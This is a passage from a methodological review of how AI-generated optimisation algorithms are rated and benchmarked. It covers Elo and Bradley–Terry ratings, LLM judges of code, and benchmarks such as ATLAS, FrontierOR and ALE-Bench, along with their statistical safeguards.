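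Tang and colleagues also tested how well the Bradley–Terry model fits real results, using eight datasets: chess, Go, tennis, Scrabble, Renju, StarCraft, Hearthstone and votes between language models' answers. For six of them, they estimated ratings from half of the games and tested whether adding these ratings improved a separate Bradley–Terry fit to the other half. For the other two, they added a different kind of information. The extra information would not help if the model were correct, but it did help, so they rejected the model on all eight datasets.

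However, Elo often predicted results better than more flexible systems, such as one that used only the past win rate of each pair of players. Tang and colleagues measured prediction error with a score where lower is better and always predicting 50% gives 0.693. For tennis, with about 7,000 players and an average of 52 matches each, Elo scored 0.624 and the pairwise win rates scored 0.682. For Hearthstone, with 27 types of card deck and about 4,600 games each, the pairwise win rates did slightly better, scoring 0.685 against Elo's 0.690.

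Elo did well on sparse data because it has only one number per player to learn. Most pairs of tennis players have met rarely or never, so their past win rate against each other predicts little. Tang and colleagues divide the total error into the error of the best possible fixed ratings and the extra error made while learning them. Flexible systems reduce the first part but increase the second. With plenty of games, they tend to predict better than Elo unless one number per player already describes the results well. On the language-model votes, with about 23,000 comparisons per model, the flexible systems did not improve on Elo.

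In a tournament of six finished optimisation algorithms, unlike in tennis, the researcher can compare every pair on every instance. Once the researcher has measured the result of A against B, there is no need to predict it from a rating.

### Update order, update factor and draws

Sequential Elo ratings depend on the order of the matches and on the update factor $K$. A common remedy is to shuffle the matches many times and average the ratings. According to *Tournament of Prompts* (2025), which uses Elo to choose instructions for language models, earlier work found that more shuffles make the ratings more robust.

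Daynauth and colleagues found that shuffling did not always produce a stable ranking. On their dataset of 11 language models, changing $K$ from 3 to 5 changed some of the ranks. When they ran the whole procedure twice with $K=25$, using 10,000 random orders each time, two models swapped places.

Such a swap probably means the two models are practically tied. With $K=25$, the difference between two ratings varies by about 66 points from one random order to another, so its average over 10,000 orders has a standard error of about 0.7 points. Models that still swap places after this averaging are likely to be within a point or two of each other. A Bradley–Terry fit removes the dependence on order and $K$, but a one-point gap would still not show which model is better.

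Draws can shrink a rating gap even when the algorithms don't change. Suppose A beats B on 20 hard instances and they draw on 30 easy ones that both solve completely. A scores 70% and leads by 147 points. Adding 50 more easy instances lowers A's score to 60% and its lead to 70 points, although A is still better on every hard instance.

The Rao–Kupper model, which *Tournament of Prompts* mentions as an extension of Elo, gives draws their own parameter $\nu\ge1$. If $\pi=10^{R/400}$ for an algorithm with rating $R$, then

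$$P(\text{A beats B})=\frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A+\nu\,\pi_B},$$

and the probability of a draw is whatever remains after both algorithms' chances of winning. For two equal algorithms and $\nu=2$, a win for A, a win for B and a draw each have a probability of one third. This avoids having to count a draw as half a win. But a single value of $\nu$ can't describe a test set in which easy instances almost always end in draws and hard ones almost never do, so separating the two groups is still worthwhile.

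### Ratings without running the code

In some recent work, a language model decides the matches by reading the code. *AutoSG* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for problems where running every candidate would take too long. In antenna design, for example, a single solver run with 300 evaluations can take 75 hours.

The system finds a relevant paper, turns its algorithm into code and has Claude Opus 4.6 write ten refined versions, which makes 11 candidates with the original. For each match, the judge reads the task and two programs, then picks a winner, with no draws allowed. The criteria in the prompt are the search strategy, the balance between exploring and refining, and the correctness of the code. The judge is told to ignore running time and not to favour longer programs.

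Each candidate plays at least six matches. After $m$ earlier matches, its update factor is

$$K=32\left(1+\frac{50}{m+10}\right),$$

which is 192 for the first match. A candidate that wins its first match against an equal therefore gains 96 points, compared with 16 under the usual $K=32$. Large updates separate the candidates quickly, but they also make the result depend heavily on a few verdicts and their order.

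The system also gives each rating a deviation, which starts at 350 and shrinks by 5% per match regardless of the results. After six matches it is 257, so the nominal 95% interval extends about 500 points on either side of the rating. Even if these intervals are taken at face value, two candidates would have to be about 1,000 points apart for their intervals not to overlap.

These ratings measure which code the judge picks as better. Running more matches would make the ratings more precise but would not correct any mistakes the judge makes consistently. The same language model writes and judges the refined programs, so it may miss the same flaw in both roles.

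Gu and colleagues checked the judge's choices in nine design runs, three for each of three kinds of task. They ran each candidate program five times, ranked the programs by performance, and saw where the judge's choice placed. They conclude that the judge reliably identifies a top performer after 35 of the 55 possible pairings. This supports using the ratings to choose a finalist, but it doesn't show that a 100-point lead corresponds to any particular difference in performance. Five runs per program also leave some doubt about the true ranks of similar programs.

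The chosen solvers also did well when Gu and colleagues ran them. On the 24 BBOB functions in 20 dimensions, with 300 evaluations per run, three of them had average ranks of 1.71, 2.71 and 3.50. The best human-designed baseline, HEBO, had 3.67, and CMA-ES had 6.88. These results are good evidence for the finished solvers, but they test the whole system, including the literature search and refinement, not just the judge.

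A judge of this kind is most useful for screening. When one solver run takes days, the judge can narrow 11 candidates to two or three, which the researchers then run. Researchers have little reason to replace measurements with a judge's opinion if a run takes seconds.

### What to publish with a rating

Average ranks have some of the same weaknesses as ratings, so direct comparisons are useful. In the BBOB results of Gu and colleagues, generated solvers took the top three places by average rank, but the third was much closer to HEBO than that ranking suggests. Each of the two had the better mean result on 12 of the 24 functions. The generated solver was significantly better on 11 functions and HEBO on nine, with no significant difference on the other four.

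A win matrix shows such cases because it lists every algorithm's score share against every other. For six algorithms, it has only 15 separate numbers. Comparing them with the shares the ratings predict is also a simple test of the rating model. In the cycle with a copy of C, the model predicts that B will beat A 58% of the time, but the matrix shows 33%.

The matrix should come with effect sizes, such as the median difference in objective value and the worst loss. For the ten instances at the start of this section, these would show that A's objective value is typically 0.1% better than B's but can be 50% worse.

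Separate ratings for each class of instance show how much the overall rating depends on the choice of test set. Suppose A and B have these results:

| Instances | A's score share | A's rating lead |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth functions | 80% | 241 |
| Rugged functions | 30% | −147 |
| Half smooth, half rugged | 55% | 35 |
| A quarter smooth, the rest rugged | 42.5% | −53 |

Algorithm A ranks above algorithm B whenever more than 40% of the test instances are smooth, so whoever assembles the test set can decide the winner. Such reversals happen in practice. The generated bin-packing heuristic FS2 ranked eighth on one collection of instances and generalised best on another. A user who knows that most of their own functions are rugged should choose B, whatever the overall rating.

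## How strictly do recent benchmarks apply these methods?

Four evaluations from 2025 and 2026 show how researchers apply these methods. Two compare generated algorithms with established solvers, one ranks them among programs people wrote in contests, and one compares the design methods that produce them.

### Generated Python against compiled solvers

In *ATLAS* (Yazdani, Omidvar and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini wrote complete algorithms for four problems. Two are vehicle-routing problems, one with limited vehicle capacity and one that adds delivery time windows. The others are flow-shop scheduling and quadratic assignment, which places facilities to minimise the cost of moving goods between them. ATLAS keeps an archive of varied algorithms, which the model refines and combines. A design run costs about $4 to $6 in model fees.

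For each problem, the researchers generated 31 design instances and 31 separate test instances. From each of five design runs, they took the algorithm that scored best on the design instances and tested it once. They would have counted a run as a failure if its algorithm had crashed, timed out or returned an invalid solution on any test instance, but this never happened.

The human-designed solvers had the same time limit per instance, from 30 seconds for capacity routing to 240 seconds for quadratic assignment, and also ran on a single processor core. Yazdani and colleagues tested three or four such solvers per problem and measured every method against the best of them:

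$$\text{gap}=100\times\frac{\bar J-\bar J_{\text{best}}}{\bar J_{\text{best}}},$$

where $\bar J$ is a method's average objective value. If the best solver's routes average 1,000 kilometres and a generated algorithm's average 1,003, the gap is 0.3%. The strongest rival design method was EoH-Full, a version of EoH that writes whole algorithms.

| Problem | ATLAS | EoH-Full | Other human-designed solvers |
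|---|---|---|---|
| Flow shop, 50 jobs | 0.347% | 0.782% | 1.787% to 2.809% |
| Capacity routing, 50 customers | 0.094% | 3.815% | 0.095% to 1.430% |
| Routing with time windows, 50 customers | 0.000% | 4.520% | 0.060% to 0.121% |
| Quadratic assignment, 50 facilities | 0.460% | 1.324% | 0.015% to 1.405% |

ATLAS came close to the best solver on each of the four problems but did not beat it on any. On capacity routing, the difference from PyVRP, the best solver there, was not statistically significant. Comparing against the best solver for each problem is a strict test, because a user would not know in advance which solver that would be.

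The time limits favour the human-designed solvers on the two routing problems. PyVRP and OR-Tools, another routing solver, run their critical parts as compiled C++, whereas the generated algorithms run as Python and can usually try fewer moves in the same time. A generated algorithm may therefore tie or lose only because of its programming language, even if its ideas are as good or better.

The gaps were wider on larger problems. With 100 customers, ATLAS trailed PyVRP by 1.820%, and with 100 jobs on 20 machines it trailed the best scheduling solver by 1.651%. Slow Python code may be part of the reason, and translating one of the generated algorithms into C++ would show how much the programming language matters. Yazdani and colleagues suspect the algorithms' numerical constants, which seem to matter more on larger problems. In ATLAS, the language model proposes new constants after reading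 the code, without the repeated trials a tuning program would run. The researchers designed new algorithms for each size, so these results don't show whether an algorithm designed for 50 customers works well with 100.

The significance tests use each instance's average over the five design runs, so they don't show how much a sixth run might differ. On capacity routing, the average gap was 0.094%, so if none of the five algorithms beat PyVRP on average, the worst had a gap of at most $5\times0.094=0.47\%$, far below EoH-Full's average. On quadratic assignment, the same calculation gives 2.3%, which is worse than EoH-Full's average, so one of the five runs could have been poor.

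### Large problems and a commercial solver

*FrontierOR* uses much larger problems, typically with about 40,000 decision variables. For each of its 180 tasks, a language model reads a plain-language description and writes a complete Python program. A tiny instance screens out faulty programs, and five large instances test the rest. The baseline is Gurobi, a commercial solver that looks for the best solution and tries to prove that no better one exists. The generated program and Gurobi each get one processor core and one hour, and the program may call Gurobi.

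The main measure, quality–time efficiency (QTE), is the share of the $M=900$ large instances on which a program comes close to Gurobi's result without taking longer:

$$\mathrm{QTE}=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}F_i\;\mathbb 1(g_i\le0.01)\;\mathbb 1(t_i\le t_i^{G}).$$

Here $F_i$ is 1 if the program returns a valid solution and 0 otherwise, $g_i$ is the fraction by which that solution is worse than Gurobi's, and $t_i$ and $t_i^G$ are the running times of the program and Gurobi. Suppose Gurobi finds a solution with an objective value of 1,000 to a minimisation problem and stops after 40 minutes. A program that returns 1,008 after 35 minutes succeeds, but one that returns 1,012 after one minute fails.

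Claude Fable 5 did best among the 12 models that wrote a program without feedback on the program's solutions. Its programs returned valid solutions on 69% of the instances and came within 1% of Gurobi's result on 60%. On 39%, they did so at least as fast as Gurobi, which is what QTE measures. On the 50 hardest tasks, the share of valid solutions fell to 65%, but QTE rose to 51% because Gurobi needed almost the whole hour on nearly all of them.

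A program can succeed on this measure without beating a strong result. Gurobi did not prove its solution optimal on 471 of the 900 instances. The median gap between its solution and the best bound it proved was 24.3% on these, so some of the solutions may be far from optimal. Gurobi also normally runs until it has proved its solution is within 0.01% of the optimum, whereas the program only has to come within 1% of Gurobi's solution. If Gurobi finds its final solution after two minutes and spends another 38 on the proof, a program that takes 30 minutes to find the same solution counts as faster.

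*FrontierOR* also rescores the programs against specialised algorithms from the source papers, which better tests whether the programs improve on the state of the art. *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (2026) uses specialised solvers and strong competition programs as its main baselines, but covers only flow-shop scheduling and the travelling salesman problem.

*FrontierOR* then tests whether a design loop can improve the programs for the 50 hardest tasks. Three systems each evaluated 20 candidates per task on one design instance, and the other four large instances served as the test set. The table shows QTE before and after:

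| Program | Design instance | Test instances |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 50% | 51% |
| OpenEvolve | 96% | 76% |
| EoH | 94% | 76% |
| CORAL | 98% | 78% |

Only slightly more than half of the improvement carried over to the test instances. CORAL, which lets several agents work on a task and share their findings, raised the test score on 22 tasks but lowered it on seven. OpenEvolve lowered it on nine and EoH on ten. Choosing candidates by their score on a single instance makes such losses likely, but using more design instances would take much longer. With a limit of up to an hour per candidate, testing 20 candidates on one instance can already take 20 hours.

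Each system produced one final program per task. This is fewer design runs per problem than in ATLAS, but the average covers separate searches on 50 tasks. Like running a solver once on each of many instances, this is suitable for estimating average performance but shows little about how reliably a system would improve the program for any particular task.

*FrontierOR* acknowledges that its few fixed instances may not represent the full range of each problem, and that its measures assess only the final solution, not progress over time. If Gurobi takes the full hour, a program that finishes in one minute gets the same credit as one that finishes in 59.

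### A human scale from programming contests

*ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) compares AI systems with people on 40 past contests from AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs programming competitions. In each contest, about a thousand people write programs for a new optimisation problem, either in a few hours or over one to two weeks. In one contest, each program had two seconds to pick 50 of 1,000 food deliveries and plan a short route for them.

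In ALE-Bench, an AI system can test its programs on 50 public cases, or on five in the ten-problem Lite version. It then submits one program for a single evaluation on hidden cases. This is stricter than AtCoder's short contests, where people see their scores on the hidden cases after each submission. The same cases decide the final ranking, so people can use those scores to select a program. AtCoder's long contests use a new, larger set of cases for the final ranking.

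AtCoder converts each contestant's rank into a number called performance, usually between 0 and 3,500, using a method similar to Elo that accounts for the other contestants' ratings. ALE-Bench simplifies this by giving an AI system the performance that matches its rank in the original contest, and it interpolates where ties leave gaps between ranks. For example, if 40th place earned 2,100, 44th earned 2,060 and the ranks between have no value, a system that ranks 42nd gets 2,080. Because the human results are fixed, adding another AI system doesn't change the other systems' scores, unlike in the tournaments described earlier.

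AtCoder also combines each person's performances into a rating, which rewards high results without penalising low ones. This encourages people to enter contests and take risks, but it overrates an erratic AI system. Suppose system A performs at 2,800 in one contest and 1,200 in nine others, while B performs at 1,500 in all ten. B has the higher average, 1,500 against 1,360. But if a simplified rating gave half the weight to the best result, a quarter to the second best and so on, A would score 2,000 and B 1,500.

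The same thing happened to OpenAI's o4-mini-high in 2025. Its rating of 2104 placed it in the top 11.8% of human contestants, but its average performance of 1520 placed it in the top 22.3%. It reached a performance of 1600 on 32.5% of the problems, compared with 56.2% for people with similar ratings. Imajuku and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating AI systems by their average performance and by how their performance is distributed across problems. Epoch AI's *ALE-Bench* page also shows average performance by default.

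They also looked for signs of memorisation. The models did no better on contests held before their training data ended than on later ones. A contest organiser also read the 12 generated programs with a performance of at least 2000 and found no copying of human submissions.

ALE-Bench compares generated programs with programs that contestants wrote under a deadline. Contestants who keep working after a contest often beat the winning score. A high rank therefore shows that a generated program beats what most contestants wrote in the time available, but not that it beats the best human-designed algorithm for the problem.

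### AI entrants in live contests

The model scores from 2025 are now out of date, and AI systems have since won live contests. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that the company's ALE-Agent came 21st in a contest with over 1,000 people in May 2025. That July, an OpenAI model came second in the heuristic division of AtCoder's world finals. The winner, Przemysław Dębiak, scored about 9.5% more, according to Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025).

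In December 2025, ALE-Agent won a four-hour contest against 804 people. Sakana AI puts the cost at about $1,300, including nearly 4,800 calls to language models. At the world finals in July 2026, an OpenAI system won the heuristic division by a wide margin. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) quotes Dębiak's guess that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that the system also won the algorithm division, though that division requires exact solutions rather than heuristics.

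Live contests rule out memorised solutions because the problem is new. The rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) also required a final test on inputs not used for the provisional ranking. The result is therefore strong evidence that OpenAI's program was better than the finalists' on that problem.

But a contest has only one problem, so winning it is weaker evidence of the system's average strength. After its win, ALE-Agent had a rating of 2592, which placed it 66th among active users. The contestants also had equal time but unequal computing resources, since no person can write and test programs as fast as a system making thousands of model calls.

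### Equal token budgets

*Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared design methods on the ALE-Bench problems with equal resources. Each search had 600,000 tokens per problem, which cost about four dollars with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every call to the model counted towards this limit, including calls used only to write notes or check whether an idea was new.

Five of the methods were:

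- best-of-N, which writes separate programs, never revises them and keeps the best;
- sequential refinement, which revises one program throughout, using its test results;
- independent refinement, which starts afresh after every six programs;
- FlashEvolve, the researchers' own method, which usually starts a new attempt from the best program so far;
- the researchers' adaptation of ShinkaEvolve, which includes programs from an archive in its prompts.

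Each method ran three times on all 40 problems with five visible cases. The researchers repeated the experiment with 50 visible cases and scored every final program on hidden cases. The scores below are average performance under ALE-Bench's official rules:

| Method | Programs tested per problem | 5 visible cases | 50 visible cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 96 | 1426 | 1399 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 27 | 1402 | 1412 |
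| Sequential refinement | 36 | 1458 | 1489 |
| Independent refinement | 54 | 1560 | 1562 |
| FlashEvolve | 41 | 1542 | 1557 |

With five visible cases, independent refinement beat ShinkaEvolve by 158 points and best-of-N by 133, and both differences were significant. With equal token budgets, ShinkaEvolve tested few programs because its archive made its prompts long. Gideoni and colleagues found that simple sampling could match ShinkaEvolve, but they gave each method the same number of programs. Comparing methods at equal tokens is fairer for a user who pays by the token.

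Increasing the visible cases from five to 50 hardly changed the scores. Extra cases do make selection more accurate, and for best-of-N the rank correlation between visible and hidden scores rose from 0.45 with one case to 0.80 with 50. But when Xu, Han and colleagues used five cases instead of 50 to choose the final program from those stored in an earlier experiment, each method lost only 10 to 35 points. On these problems, five cases were usually enough to pick a good program, perhaps partly because the visible and hidden cases of a problem come from the same generator.

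The benefit of independent restarts is less clear. Independent refinement scored 102 points more than sequential refinement with five visible cases and 73 more with 50. The researchers did not test whether the first difference was significant, and the second was not. Starting from the best program instead of afresh made no clear difference either. It scored 41 points more in a separate test with five runs per method, but that test could detect only differences of about 47 points or more.

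Fresh starts did help on one problem, where FlashEvolve scored zero in nine of 18 runs. In each of those nine runs, the first program it kept passed none of the visible cases, yet remained the starting point for every later attempt that built on the best program. Without that problem, FlashEvolve leads independent refinement by three points instead of trailing it by 18.

Such failures also make a single run on the benchmark less reliable. A zero on one problem where a system usually scores 1,800 lowers its 40-problem average by 45 points. Imajuku and colleagues expected little variation between runs, because each contest involves a long process of trial and error, and they ran each system once per problem. In the experiment above, the 40-problem average varied between runs with a standard deviation of 13 to 111 points, depending on the method and the number of visible cases. With three runs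 per method, Xu, Han and colleagues could detect differences of about 61 points.

FlashEvolve's developers wrote down their predictions before each experiment and corrected for multiple tests. They also checked whether it did better on the ten problems they had used to develop it. It led best-of-N by 260 points on those ten and by 67 on the other 30, where the lead was not statistically significant. The overall lead of 116 points therefore probably overstates what a user would gain on new problems.

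They then ran the methods on ten contests from after the model's knowledge cutoff, scoring each program as a percentage of the best result on each case. FlashEvolve led ShinkaEvolve by 15.4 percentage points, but its 2.3-point lead over best-of-N was not significant. Independent refinement scored 73.2%, slightly below best-of-N's 75.2%. Differences of less than about 12 points are uncertain with so few contests, but these results don't support the claim that refinement beats best-of-N on new problems.

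The scoring rules also affect the size of the leads. With 50 visible cases, FlashEvolve led best-of-N by 158 points under the official rules and by 233 under the researchers' own rules, which allowed 10% more time and, in short contests, gave partial credit to programs that failed some cases.

The study also lists newer results for ALE-Bench Lite. In 2025, ALE-Agent scored 1879 at about $100 per problem. The agents in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) scored up to 2121 with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on a budget of at most $20 per run. With the smaller Gemini 3 Flash and a $5 limit, the best agent averaged 1790 over ten runs. The $5 limit excludes the cost of using a stronger model to rewrite the agent 85 times beforehand.

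### Common and rare safeguards

| Evaluation | Instances | Baseline | Repetitions | Measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yazdani and colleagues | 31 design and 31 test instances per problem | Three or four human-designed solvers per problem | Five design runs | Gap to the best solver at the time limit | Gaps of 0.000% to 0.460% at the standard sizes |
| *FrontierOR* | Five large instances for each of 180 tasks; the design loops use one and hold out four | Gurobi, one core and one hour | One program per task and method | Share of instances within 1% of Gurobi and at least as fast | 39% without a design loop; up to 78% with one on the hardest tasks |
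| Imajuku and colleagues | 40 contests with public and hidden cases | Programs by human contestants | One run per problem in 2025 | Average performance | 1520 for the best model with refinement in 2025 |
| Xu, Han and colleagues | The same 40 contests with 5 or 50 visible cases, a second benchmark and ten newer contests | Other design methods with equal tokens | Usually three runs per method | Average performance | With five cases, FlashEvolve led best-of-N by 116 points and independent refinement led it by 133 |

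All four evaluations hide the test instances during design, limit the running time of the finished programs and check the solutions independently. Three also check for memorisation. *FrontierOR* uses questions about paper titles, Imajuku and colleagues compare contest dates, and Xu, Han and colleagues use newer contests. Repeated design runs on the same problem are less common. Only Xu, Han and colleagues combine them with predictions made in advance and intervals that cover variation between runs and between problems.

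None of the four benchmarks publishes curves showing how solution quality changes during a solver run. They also rarely test algorithms on unfamiliar kinds of instance. For example, ATLAS designs new algorithms for each problem size, and the hidden cases in ALE-Bench resemble the visible ones.

How much a missing safeguard matters depends on the claim. Without curves, nobody can tell whether ATLAS or PyVRP would be ahead after three seconds, but the comparison after 30 seconds is still valid. OpenAI's victory in the 2026 finals shows that its program was the best in that contest, even without a second design run. Predicting how the same system would do in the next contest would take repeated runs on many problems.
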